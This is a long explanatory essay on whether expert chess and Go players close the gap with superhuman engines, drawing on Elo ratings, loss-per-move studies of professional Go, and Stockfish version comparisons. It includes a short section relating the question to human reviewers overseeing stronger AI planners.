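# Whether human learning narrows the gap between experts and superhuman game engines

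## Engines, ratings and the question of whether people can keep up

A game engine is a computer program that chooses and evaluates moves in a board game such as chess or Go. Engines became stronger than the best human chess players by the mid-2000s and stronger than the best Go players in 2016. Experts kept playing both games and began to study with the programs that beat them. Both games now have long written records of how skilled people played before and after much stronger engines became available. These records can help show whether people who learn from a stronger system get closer to its level or whether it improves faster than they can.

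### How an engine chooses a move

An engine combines search with evaluation. Starting from the position on the board, it generates the legal moves, the replies to those moves, and so on, which yields a branching tree of possible continuations. Except near the end of a game, the tree is far too large to follow to the finish, so the engine stops partway and evaluates the positions it has reached, giving each a number that estimates how good it is for one side. Chess engines usually express this number in hundredths of a pawn, so +150 means an advantage worth about a pawn and a half. Go engines estimate the probability of winning, and some also estimate the lead in points. A classical chess engine then works back through the tree, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself, and plays the move that leads to the best score.

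Deep Blue, the machine IBM built to play world champion Garry Kasparov, relied heavily on search. It examined 200 million positions a second, according to IBM's company history, *Deep Blue*. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, said in an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *How IBM's Deep Blue Beat World Champion Chess Player Garry Kasparov* that the machine also improved partly through better evaluation, because the team had taught it to detect more patterns in a position and assign values to them.

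AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, got its evaluation from neural networks instead. One network proposes moves, another estimates who is winning, and a search that samples continuations combines their outputs. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, a leading conventional engine. Stockfish's developers later gave it a neural evaluation too. Nobody can read a large network term by term, as a programmer can read a handwritten evaluation, so a student has to learn from the engine's moves, its numerical evaluations and the continuations it expects.

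### When engines passed the best players

When chess engines overtook the best human players depends on what counts as overtaking. Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996 and lost the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997, the first time a reigning champion had lost a match to a machine under standard tournament time limits. Deep Blue won two games of the rematch, Kasparov won one, and they drew three. Six games are weak evidence of which was stronger, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, warns against inferring from the result that Deep Blue had the higher rating. IBM retired the machine afterwards, so there were no further games to settle which was stronger.

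Programs on ordinary computers overtook the best human players over the next decade. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had succeeded Kasparov as champion, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz after practicing for several months with a copy of the program. Kasparov drew two matches against engines in 2003. In November 2005 Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in the last known human win against a top engine under normal tournament conditions. Kramnik played Deep Fritz again in late 2006, once more with an advance copy, and lost 4–2 without winning a game. One of his two losses came from overlooking a mate in one move, so the score slightly overstates the engine's advantage. Still, the engine had improved more than he had over those four years. Nobody staged a major match on even terms after that.

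AI Impacts also dates the crossing to 2006, based on ratings. That year, the engine Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates programs by playing them against one another. The highest human rating up to then was Kasparov's 2851. AI Impacts estimates that engines took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to this point, though it doesn't put much trust in its sources for the early programs.

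The best Go players stayed ahead of engines for ten years longer. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals of his generation, 4–1 in March 2016, and beat Ke Jie of China 3–0 in 2017. Professionals could replay its games, but they saw only the moves. From October 2017, open-source engines such as Leela Zero let them set up any position and see the estimated win probability, how much of it a different move would lose, and how the engine would answer that move. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) treats AlphaGo's arrival and the release of open-source engines as separate events because players could only imitate AlphaGo's moves until the engines let them investigate the reasons for those moves.

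### What a rating difference means

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. The number means nothing alone. The difference between two players' numbers predicts their expected score, which is the average result per game when a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. For a player rated d points above the opponent,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

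With a lead of 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.56, or about 0.64 points per game. A lead of 400 gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* expresses the same rule as odds, with a 400-point lead making the stronger player a ten-to-one favorite. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

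Different mixes of wins, draws and losses can produce the same expected score. A score of 64 out of 100 could mean 64 wins and 36 losses, or 28 wins and 72 draws. The second pattern is more realistic at the top level of chess, where draws are common.

The International Chess Federation's official table (FIDE, 2023) differs slightly from the formula. It gives the stronger side an expected score of 0.64 for a lead of 100 points, 0.92 for 400, and 1.0 for anything above 735. The two differ because Elo based his table on the bell curve, while the formula uses a logistic curve, which has fatter tails. The discrepancy hardly matters between two humans, but it matters somewhat more between people and engines, because the table gives the same score for a lead of 800 as for a lead of 1,200. Under the formula, the weaker side's expected score falls from about one point in a hundred games at 800 to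 one in a thousand at 1,200, though it would take a very long match to detect the difference.

The way ratings change makes it hard to compare people with engines. After each game, a player gains or loses K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that FIDE sets at 10 for players who have reached 2400. If such a player draws with someone rated 100 points lower, they score 0.5 against an expected 0.64 and lose 1.4 points. Ratings change only through games between players in the same pool, and adding 100 points to every rating in that pool would leave every prediction the same.

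Human and engine ratings come from separate pools. FIDE lists only players registered through a national chess federation, while engine lists are based on games between engines. Because people and engines rarely play each other, the two scales can drift apart by any amount without anyone noticing. The maintainers of the Swedish list tried to keep it in line with human ratings. Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* records that they lowered the whole list six times between 1985 and 1989, by 3 to 70 points each time, and by another 100 in 2000 because the top engines looked too high beside the top humans. In 2006, Rybka's rating was 51 points above Kasparov's record, a lead about half the size of that last correction. The matches of 2005 and 2006 are therefore better evidence of when engines overtook humans than the difference in ratings is.

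The same caution applies to every later comparison between human and engine ratings, including comparisons of the best engines, now above 3600 on one widely used list, with the human record of 2882. The rating difference between two engines on the same list is sound, as is the difference between two grandmasters, but the difference between an engine and a human is a rough guess. AI Impacts thinks the human record is itself probably higher because players have had engines to learn from.

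### Measuring the gap without ratings

One way around the problem is to grade the moves. Loss per move is how much worse a move is than an engine's choice in the same position, and researchers express it in win probability, in points, or in hundredths of a pawn. The procedure has three steps. The engine picks its own move, then evaluates the position after that move and the position after the move the person actually played, and the researcher subtracts. In the version that Shin and colleagues use for Go,

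loss = V(position after the engine's move) − V(position after the player's move),

where V is the engine's estimate of the player's chance of winning.

Suppose that in a chess game the engine's best move would leave White ahead by 40 hundredths of a pawn, but the move White plays leaves an advantage of 15. The loss is 25 hundredths of a pawn. In Go, if the engine's move would keep Black's chance of winning at 55% and Black's own move brings it to 51.5%, the loss is 3.5 percentage points. Shin and colleagues found a similar mean loss, 3.49 points, across about 1.36 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. The median was only 1.68, because most moves lose little and a minority of large losses pulls the mean up.

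The measure needs only the record of a game, so researchers can apply it to people who never faced an engine. Unlike a count of moves that match the engine's, it also distinguishes a slight slip from a disaster. If one reference engine grades the games of every year, a move from 2014 and a move from 2020 fall on the same scale. But the zero on that scale is the reference engine's choice of move, which stands in for perfect play (play that never worsens the result obtainable against best replies) and may itself be a mistake. Shin and colleagues also point out that the reference engine has to be clearly stronger than the people it grades, since a program of merely human strength could not judge their moves reliably. And a "win probability" here is the engine's own estimate, which may not match how often real players go on to win from the position.

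A handicap, also called odds, gives the weaker side a head start, and the size of the head start needed to make the contest even measures the gap between the players. In chess the stronger side usually gives up a piece. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 when Komodo began each game without one of its knights, so a knight was more than enough to close the gap between those opponents under those conditions. In Go the weaker side places extra stones on the board before play begins. In July 2026 the top-ranked professional Shin Jinseo won a match against the engine KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which put him about 18.5 points ahead at the start, according to a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Handicaps are useful for tracking improvement because they make the results closer, whereas a 99–1 loss on even terms is almost no evidence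 of whether the loser has improved.

Rating, loss per move and handicap can give different results for the same players in the same years, because each compares those players with something different.

### Why the question matters outside games

Shin and colleagues suggest using their measure in fields such as medicine, where people may keep the final decision even when an AI system decides better than they do. In this arrangement, an AI system, the planner, proposes plans, and a person, the reviewer, must judge each plan before anyone carries it out. How much protection this gives depends on whether the reviewer can tell a good plan from a bad one. A reviewer who cannot follow a plan may approve it on trust, which makes the review nearly useless, or reject it and ask for one that is easier to follow but often worse. The legibility cost is the performance lost by using only plans that reviewers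 understand.

As a hypothetical example using chess ratings, suppose a planner is rated 400 points above an opponent when it may play any move, but only 100 points above when it may play only moves its reviewers understand. The restriction lowers its rating by 300 points and its expected score from 0.91 to 0.64 per game, a loss of about 27 game points in every hundred games. If teaching brings the reviewers closer to the planner's strength, they can approve more of its moves and the loss may shrink. If the planner gains strength faster than the reviewers do, the loss may grow even as the reviewers improve.

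Games are a favorable setting for testing whether people can keep up with machines. The rules are fixed, the goal is clear, the result arrives within hours, and anyone can check a puzzling move with a free engine as often as they like. If experts cannot keep up even there, there is little reason to expect reviewers to do so in medicine or engineering. Success in games would be weaker evidence, since much of what makes them easy to learn from is missing elsewhere. Researchers grade human moves with a stronger engine, whereas a person reviewing a machine's work is the weaker party judging the stronger, so the point that Shin and colleagues make about authority counts against the human. A person may well recognize a good plan without having been able to devise it, but skill at choosing moves does not by itself establish skill at judging someone else's.

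The record of chess and Go supports at least three readings. The first is that learning narrows the gap, because experts who study with engines come to choose moves closer in quality to the engine's. The second is that the gap keeps widening, because engines improve faster than the people who study them. The third is that teaching mainly lifts weaker players toward the level of the best and helps the best much less. These readings conflict less than they seem to, since a professional may make smaller errors on average than a decade ago, as measured by a fixed engine, and still be further behind the newest engine.

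## Evidence from Go that learning narrows the gap

The best evidence that strong players get stronger by studying with engines comes from Go. Engines overtook the top professionals in 2016, and nineteen months later professionals got programs they could study with. Researchers can therefore compare the same players' moves before and after. Researchers using two different reference engines have found that professionals now lose less per move, at least in the first quarter of a game. The evidence for the later stages, where professionals lose the most, is much weaker.

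### The Human-AI Gap

Shin and colleagues call their version of loss per move the Human-AI Gap. In their notation, the gap at move k is

Δₖ = V(Sₖ₊₁(aₖᴬᴵ); θᴬᴵ) − V(Sₖ₊₁(aₖᴴ); θᴬᴵ).

The player faces position Sₖ and chooses the move aₖᴴ, while the engine would have chosen aₖᴬᴵ. Sₖ₊₁(a) is the position after move a, V is again the estimated chance of winning, and θᴬᴵ stands for the parameters of the engine's neural network, which determine how it evaluates positions. Both terms use θᴬᴵ, so the engine evaluates both moves. Nobody can observe the parameters that would describe a person's own evaluation of positions, but the formula does not require them.

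Leela Zero was the reference engine for the 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals. The mean loss was 3.49 percentage points, but a quarter of the moves lost less than 0.39 points and another quarter lost more than 4.51.

Two checks suggest that the measure reflects real skill, and they also give a sense of scale. First, over roughly the first 150 moves, winners gave up 3.43 points per move and losers 3.88, a difference of 0.45. Second, a 13-year-old professional confessed to using an engine during an online tournament game in September 2020. Her average loss over the first 50 moves of that game was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her 51 other games.

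### Seeing the moves and seeing the reasons

The study divides the games into three periods. The first runs from January 2014 to AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol in March 2016. In the second, which lasted until October 2017, professionals could see only AlphaGo's moves, including those from 50 games it played against itself. The third begins with the release of Leela Zero, which also gave professionals evaluations and expected continuations.

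In all three periods, the average loss is small at the start of a game, largest in the middle, and smaller again toward the end, when few sensible moves remain. The loss at each stage barely changed between the first and second periods. In the third, 2017–2020, it dropped clearly, but only over the first 50 moves. From move 51 to move 140, it matched the loss from before AlphaGo. Shin and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Professionals may have neglected the part of the game where they had most to gain, or they may have worked hard on it without improving, because middlegame positions are too complicated and varied to yield general lessons.

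Shin and colleagues then calculated each player's average loss over the first 50 moves for each month and removed the stable differences between players. The monthly figure stayed roughly level until late 2017 and then fell. They conclude that professionals learned from the engine's reasoning but little from its moves alone.

The timing is consistent with that conclusion, but also with others. AlphaGo left only a hundred or so games to study, whereas Leela Zero could suggest a move in any position a player set up, so players had more material as well as a different kind. The third period also came later. If professionals needed a couple of years to absorb AlphaGo's ideas, their play would have improved after 2017 even if they had learned nothing from the evaluations.

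### Professionals in military service

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that something else changed around 2017. Shin and colleagues therefore looked for professionals who had missed the engines, and found them in the army. South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Most live on base, with a short leave every other month, and have neither the time nor a powerful enough computer to study with an engine. The comparison group consists of players who were in service when the programs appeared and who went without them for at least six months. The study compares the two groups with the equation

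Δᵢₜ = αᵢ + τₜ + β × (player i had access) × (month t is after the engines' arrival) + εᵢₜ.

Δᵢₜ is player i's average loss in month t. The term αᵢ accounts for whatever is constant about the player, τₜ accounts for whatever affected all players that month, and εᵢₜ is noise. The coefficient β is the extra change in loss among players who had access, so a negative β means that access helped.

| Months that count as "after" | β (percentage points per move) | Standard error |
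|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to October 2017, AlphaGo's moves only | −0.076 | 0.133 |
| October 2017 to March 2020, open-source engines | −0.278 | 0.094 |
| Both periods together | −0.157 | 0.099 |

Only the estimate for the open-source period is clearly different from zero. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to −0.09.

Army service might make players worse regardless of engines. To test this, Shin and colleagues compared players who served in 2015 with players who didn't, using only games from before AlphaGo. The difference was 0.081 points with a standard error of 0.090, so they found no sign that service alone changes the quality of moves. However, the estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval of about −0.10 to 0.26 is consistent with a modest effect.

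It is also somewhat unclear what access means here, because by 2018 a conscript was cut off both from engines and from colleagues who used them every day. The colleagues' new ideas may have mattered as much as private study. This makes little difference to whether experts can learn from engines, since the ideas came from engines either way, but it leaves uncertain how the learning happened.

The table provides weaker evidence that seeing the moves alone was not enough. The estimates for the two periods differ by 0.20 points, with a standard error of about 0.16 if the estimates are independent. The first estimate is so imprecise that AlphaGo's games could have helped almost as much as the engines did. The army comparison supports the claim that access to open-source engines improved play, but it can't isolate the effect of the evaluations.

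A drop of 0.28 points per move is small beside the mean loss of 3.49, but over the 25 moves each player makes in the first 50, it would add up to about seven percentage points of win probability. The teenager who cheated cut her loss by 1.33 points per move. Professionals who studied with an engine beforehand improved about a fifth as much as she did by consulting one during play, though this comparison is rough because her figure comes from a single game.

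### Seven decades of opening moves

The Korean records start only two years before AlphaGo, which is too short a run to tell a sudden improvement from a long, slow one. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, went back to 1950. They graded more than 5.8 million professional moves from a commercial archive, Games of Go on Disk, with a newer engine, KataGo. For each move they calculated a Decision Quality Index:

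DQI = 100 − (win rate after the engine's move − win rate after the player's move).

This measure is 100 minus the Human-AI Gap, so a move with a gap of 3.5 points scores 96.5. They took each player's median score for each year and estimated how each year differed from 1950, holding the player constant. This compares each professional's moves with their own moves in other years, which guards against changes in who was playing.

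The researchers had expected gradual progress, but the quality of play stayed almost flat for 66 years and then rose after 2016. A Belgian press report, translated by a forum user (Knotwilg, in *AI makes humans better*), gives values of about −0.2 to 0.2 from 1950 to 2015 and an average of about 0.7 from 2018 to 2021. These must be differences from the 1950 level, since the raw index is close to 100. The figures are second-hand, but they agree with the study's own regression, in which ordinary moves improved by 0.60 points after the engines arrived.

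Professionals studied openings intensively, so their sixty-six years without progress are odd. In a footnote to the journal version, Shin and colleagues note that the quality of the first ten moves seemed to rise slightly in the 1980s and then fall back. They suggest that professionals may have found better openings but dropped them because they couldn't tell how good the new moves were. Before engines, the main evidence for a new idea was whether the player who tried it won, and players often followed a good opening move with a mistake in the middlegame.

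The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, because the Korean data had shown no learning beyond that point. It confirms that opening play improved and puts the improvement in historical perspective, but it adds nothing about the middlegame or endgame. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (TuesdayBornWhale, 2025), a blog post by a competitive player, rejects the study's conclusion and argues from the same data that engines have had minimal impact on human performance. The improvement in opening play seems hard to dispute, given the long flat stretch before it, but its practical importance is less clear. An amateur in the forum thread wrote that he very rarely loses a game in the opening and nearly always loses through mistakes in middlegame fighting. Professionals make smaller mistakes, but theirs also peak in the middlegame.

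### New moves and memorized ones

Professionals might have learned to play better moves by memorizing engine openings, without improving their judgment. Shin and colleagues spent much of their 2023 paper on this possibility.

They first measured novelty. In each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence nobody in the archive had played before and subtracted its move number from 60, so earlier departures from known play score higher. As the archive grows, new sequences should appear later in the game, and for decades they did. After 2016–2017, the score rose sharply because players were departing from known play sooner.

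The new moves also got better. Before the engines, a game's first novel move was 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterward, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. Novel moves thus improved more but were still about 0.09 points worse, although Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported that they had come to contribute more to decision quality than known ones. These moves cannot directly account for much of the overall improvement, since a game has only one of them among its first 60 moves. Novelty may have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that players handled better, but the paper leaves open whether it caused any of the improvement.

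Three tests address memorization more directly. Shin and colleagues first excluded the professionals' moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and found that the quality of the rest still rose after 2016. Quality also improved between moves 21 and 50, where a player can hardly have memorized the right reply because 99% of games have reached a sequence new to the archive by move 21. Finally, players improved on moves made just after an opponent had departed from the engine's line, where a memorized sequence runs out.

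These results make it unlikely that players were only reciting whole-board openings, but they may still have been relying on memorized local patterns. Much of the opening in Go consists of standard corner sequences, and a player can use one learned from an engine at move 30 on a board that nobody has seen before. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may also be memorized, since it may be KataGo's second choice or the first choice of the engine the player studied with. The rise probably reflects both better judgment and many local patterns borrowed from engines, but the published tests don't show how much each contributed. Knotwilg, an amateur, describes something between recitation and deep understanding, in which frequent engine reviews replaced bad habits with rules of thumb such as avoiding slow connections.

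### More complicated games, and the errors in them

If professionals have absorbed some of the engines' way of playing, the change should show beyond the opening. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) looks for it by measuring "strategic tension", the degree to which the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another.

KataGo can predict which side will own each point on the board at the end of the game. Cerioli and colleagues treat the groups of stones and the contested areas as nodes in a network. They add a stone at a random empty point, record how the predicted ownership of each node shifts, and repeat this with other points. The link between two nodes is stronger when their shifts are large and go together, and when the nodes are close to each other. It also depends on how many free points the groups have and how big the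 contested areas are. The tension of the position is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths. It is high when many areas are strongly linked, so that one move can change the status of several at once, and low when players can settle each area separately. Adding up the average tension over the first 200 moves gives a single number for a set of games.

For top professional games from 1980 to 2026, with about 150 games in each four-year group, the number was fairly stable until 2007, climbed from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019, and then settled above its pre-2008 level. By this measure, modern professionals are a little below Leela Zero on a small search budget, and closer to it than their predecessors were.

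The engines' contribution to this climb is less certain than the paper's title implies, because the climb began eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues connect it with early programs such as Crazy Stone, which appeared around 2006, but those programs were weaker than professionals, who had little reason to copy them. Something else must have contributed to the climb in those years, though the peak after 2016 fits the arrival of AlphaGo.

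Higher tension also doesn't mean stronger play. Beginners' games have extremely high tension, more than games of random moves, because beginners start fights everywhere and settle none of them. Tension falls steadily as amateurs improve. Cerioli and colleagues use this to argue that the rise among professionals can't be a by-product of general improvement, which would have pushed tension down. The argument works, but it means that the trend is evidence of a change in style. The trend doesn't show whether professionals play these complicated positions well, though the paper has some data on that.

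Cerioli and colleagues used KataGo to grade 200 professional games from after 2016, counting a move as an error if it lost more than three points of territory. Professionals erred on 4.4% of moves and engines on 2.1% when each game was followed only until one side's chance of winning passed 90%. The researchers used this cutoff because engines that are winning easily give points away to stay safe, and engines that are losing play on long after a person would have resigned. Without the cutoff, professionals erred on 5% of moves and engines on 21%.

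The professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, but their error rate was about 5 to 10% between moves 80 and 150 and approached 15% around moves 170 to 190. Tiredness and short thinking time may explain part of the late increase. The engines' error rate stayed low throughout, even though some of these tournament programs were no stronger than amateurs. The paper has no comparable error rates for professionals before 2016, so it can't show whether they have improved in the middlegame. It does show that they still have much room to improve there, which is consistent with the lack of progress after move 50 in the Korean data.

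### Openings changed quickly and then settled

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) covers the longest period of the studies here, with 118,348 games between human players since 1600. It classifies the games by their first two moves, which largely determine the type of opening that follows. It then measures how much the mix of openings changed from one year to the next using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two years have the same mix and grows as they differ.

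The statistic rose sharply in 2018, soon after open-source engines appeared, but in the most recent years it has returned to its level before AlphaGo. Moves three to five followed the same pattern. Beheim also found no new families of openings after 2016. Professionals in the 1930s changed opening theory far more than the engines did.

This is compatible with the jump in novelty in the 2023 study because the two studies cover different parts of the opening. Players still begin in familiar ways and depart from known sequences a few moves later.

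Beheim suggests that the disruption was modest because centuries of trial and error had brought human openings fairly close to those that engines play. Modern engines learn by playing against themselves, without human games, yet they arrive at many of the openings that people had already settled on. If this explanation is right, the measured improvement came in the part of the game where professionals had the least left to gain.

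### Other explanations, and whether the gains continued

Professional Go was already changing before engines arrived. Online servers had connected players around the world since the early 1990s, and digital archives had made their games available to everyone. Beheim found that openings had been changing faster ever since. The internet is a plausible cause of the rise in tension after 2008, but it doesn't explain the rise in move quality well, because the quality index stayed flat through more than twenty years of the internet and rose only when the engines came.

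Cheating could have inflated the scores for 2020 and 2021, because professional tournaments moved online during the pandemic and the teenager was probably not the only player tempted to cheat. But it can't have caused the improvement in the Korean data, which stop in March 2020, or the rise that was already visible by 2018.

A reference engine may also overrate players who have adopted the style of similar engines, which would make the measurement circular. Leela Zero and KataGo give results in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring, but the two engines are closely related. An average over all professionals can also hide large differences by age, country and skill.

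None of these studies assigned engines to players at random, and the 2023 paper says only that engines "may have" improved human decisions. A stronger claim seems justified for the opening, where the quality of play had been flat for decades, rose within about two years of the engines' release, and rose less among players who were in the army at the time. Studying with engines is by far the most likely cause.

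It is less clear whether the improvement continued. Most signs suggest a quick gain followed by a plateau. Tension peaked in 2016–2019 and has since held at a somewhat lower level, and turnover in openings is back to normal. But neither measures skill, and professionals could keep improving within openings that no longer change. The series that measures move quality ends in 2021.

Professionals have not stopped studying. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋"人机大战"开打* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, spends more than ten hours a day with engines and plays the engine's suggested move 37.5% of the time, against an average of 28.5%. Lee Sedol, now retired, compared the difference in strength between himself and Shin to that between heaven and earth, according to 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다[AI월드 2026]*. Lee's remark compares a retired champion with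 one at his peak, so age may account for part of the difference. The matching rates are more concrete, but they show only how far Shin is ahead of his colleagues today, with no equivalent figures from 2018 or 2021 for comparison.

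## Evidence from chess that the gap keeps widening

The Go studies measure people against a fixed engine, so they can show that people improved but not whether they kept pace with newer engines. Chess provides better evidence on this question. Chess engines passed the best players about twenty years ago and kept getting stronger. The best players also improved for part of that time, but by much less, and the highest human rating dates from 2014.

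### Ratings since 1990

Magnus Carlsen reached a rating of 2882 in May 2014, and nobody has matched it since. Howard (2026), in *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, suggests that this may be close to the limit for a human player. Carlsen still led the world list in December 2026, but his rating had fallen to 2804, his lowest since November 2010, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind (ChessBase, *FIDE ratings*, 2026).

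The longest record of engine ratings is the Swedish list, which ran until the end of 2023. Its final edition, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023), is based on 164,540 games between programs. For the years since, Pohl (2026) maintains a list that compares successive versions of Stockfish.

| Year | Highest human rating to date | Leading engine | Engine list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2800 (Kasparov) | 2138 | Swedish |
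| 2000 | 2851 (Kasparov) | 2607 | Swedish |
| 2010 | 2851 (Kasparov) | 3227 | Swedish |
| 2020 | 2882 (Carlsen) | 3573 | Swedish |
| 2023 | 2882 (Carlsen) | 3586 | Swedish, final edition |
| 2026 | 2882 (Carlsen) | 3905 (Stockfish 19) | Pohl |

Between 1990 and 2023, the record human rating rose by 82 points, while the top engine rating on the Swedish list rose by 1,448. Humans and engines are rated in separate pools, so the difference within any one row is only a rough guess, but no plausible error in matching the scales could explain such a large difference in gains.

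Some of the engines' rise came from faster computers. The largest jump on the Swedish list, 303 points between 2007 and 2008, coincided with the testers' move from an old single-core machine to a quad-core one. Over the next five years, on the same hardware, the top rating rose from 3238 to 3241. The engines' lead therefore did not grow steadily, at least on this list. Faster hardware still counts toward the gap between humans and engines, because a human player faces the program and the computer together, but its effect should be subtracted when measuring progress in programming.

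The jump in the last row comes mostly from switching rating lists. Stockfish 16 had 3582 points on the final Swedish list and has 3811 on Pohl's, a difference of 229. Other lists differ by as much. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one form of chess with shuffled starting positions and 3829 in another. Pohl calls his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engines this strong no longer have a realistic rating on the human scale.

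### The deadlock of 2003

Before engines had overtaken the best players, *Are chess computers improving faster than grandmasters?* (Sonas, 2003) examined 742 games that leading engines had played over fifteen years against people with FIDE ratings. Sonas grouped the games into three-year spans and calculated the engines' performance rating in each, meaning the rating that would account for their results. This rating rose by about 30 points a year. Because the opponents were human, Sonas took this as the rate at which engines were gaining on people, after accounting for any human improvement.

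He then divided the opponents at a rating of 2550, roughly the level of the world's top 200. The engines had made almost all their gains against the weaker group. In the two or three years before he wrote, they had finished every tournament against these players with at least four more wins than losses. He found that they were doing no better against players above 2550 than they had three years earlier. Players between 2550 and 2700 were still scoring 35 to 40% against them, and the last seven events against players above 2700 had all ended level. Sonas concluded that the best humans were improving as fast as the engines, and that they might still be deadlocked ten years later.

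The deadlock lasted about two more years, until the matches of 2005 and 2006. By 2008 the top program on the Swedish list was rated 447 points above the 2003 leader, partly because of the new hardware.

Sonas probably had too few games against strong players to detect a widening gap. If engines had gained 30 points a year on players rated between 2550 and 2700, those players' score would have dropped over three years from 37.5% to about 26%. A change of that size is easy to miss in a few dozen games. Strong players had also learned how to play against machines, as Kramnik did with his advance copy of Deep Fritz. This skill can earn draws against a stronger opponent for a while, but much of it depends on weaknesses that programmers can fix in the next version.

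His division at 2550 still reflects a real difference between players. For several years the gap with engines widened for most professionals but not for the very best, and then it widened for everyone.

### What each new version adds

Humans and engines no longer play serious matches on even terms, so the evidence that engines kept improving comes from engines playing each other. According to its developers, Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 Elo points in matches against the preceding version, Stockfish 17 and 18 each gained up to 46, and Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44. A 46-point lead means an expected score of about 57 out of 100.

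The last three gains add up to 136 points. The Elo model allows them to be added because it represents each player's strength as a single number, but real engines don't follow the model that closely. Pohl tested the sum by having Stockfish 19 play 3,000 games against each of its predecessors, on identical laptops with the same thinking time. Version 16 scored 36.9%, which puts it 94 points behind. The three steps between the two versions came to 35, 29 and 30 points, for a total almost a third below the advertised 136.

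One reason is that the developers' "up to" figure is the best result from their tests, and the conditions that produced it may not favor the next release. A match between two versions of the same engine can also exaggerate an improvement. The new version finds nearly everything the old one finds and a little more, and that small advantage decides a large share of the games. An unrelated engine has different strengths and weaknesses, so the same improvement may matter less against it.

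The choice of openings matters even more. Engines at this level draw most games that start from ordinary openings, which pushes scores toward 50% and rating differences toward zero. Pohl therefore starts the games from openings chosen to avoid draws and has each engine play both sides. In his current set of 39,000 games, White won 14,231, Black won 41, and the rest were draws. The starting positions evidently favor White heavily, so his test measures how often an engine can win from the better side and avoid losing from the worse one. This is a sensible way to separate two very strong programs, but it produces larger rating differences than normal play would.

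In the Swedish tests, where programs chose their own openings from a prepared book, newer versions sometimes showed little or no gain. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022) rated Stockfish 15 at 3574 after 480 games, 17 points above version 14 and level with version 13. A year later, version 16 was 9 points above version 15. With a few hundred games per engine, the margins of error on that list were 35 to 50 points either way, so the testers could hardly have detected a real gain of 50 points.

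None of these figures measures a gain against people. If Stockfish 16 was 700 points stronger than the best human and version 19 is 94 points stronger again, the engine's expected score against that human rises from 98.3% to 99.0%, or by less than one point in a hundred games. Some of the improvement may also be in positions that a human would lose before reaching. For example, a newer engine may defend slightly worse endgames more reliably against other engines, which makes no difference against a grandmaster who has already lost by then. Matches in which the engine starts a piece down would better measure its gains against people.

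Still, regardless of rating scale, Stockfish 19 beats Stockfish 16 by about 63 to 37 on the same hardware, and no human could compete with Stockfish 16. On one thread of Pohl's laptops, version 19 examines about 500,000 positions a second. Deep Blue examined 400 times as many in 1997, so most of the progress since then must lie in what engines do with each position. According to the announcement of Stockfish 17, someone who upgraded from Stockfish 14 to 17 could analyze games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality.

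In 2020 AI Impacts counted at least fourteen years of engine progress beyond the human record and knew of no particular upper bound. The count is now twenty years. Pohl's last two steps, of 29 and 30 points, show no sign of slowing, though perfect play must set a limit somewhere.

### Four decades of moves by the best players

People's moves can show whether they improved in absolute terms over the same period, which their ratings can't. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) graded more than 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021. For each year, they took the 20 players with the highest FIDE ratings, the 20 best under 20 and the 20 best over 65, and collected every tournament game these players had played that year at normal speed. Their opponents made about half of the moves. The researchers left out the first ten moves of each game, which players at this level mostly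 know by heart, and everything after move 60.

The reference engine was Stockfish 16. Bilalić and colleagues put its rating at over 3550, about 700 points above Carlsen's at the time, and state that this gives it a win probability of about 99.9%. They add that Carlsen would need about a thousand games to have a chance of winning one. Under the Elo formula, however, a 700-point difference gives the engine an expected score of 98.3%, so Carlsen would collect between one and two points in a hundred games, perhaps as three or four draws. An expected score of 99.9% would take a difference of about 1,200 points. Their remark about a single win in a thousand games could still be right, because nearly all of Carlsen's points might come from draws, but nobody has played the games needed to test it.

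The 3550 rating also overstates the grader's strength. It applies to an engine with plenty of time, whereas Bilalić and colleagues stopped the search at a depth of 15, which means fifteen moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. This search can still catch most human errors, but it is less reliable on the fine choices that separate one elite player from another, which would tend to make small improvements harder to detect.

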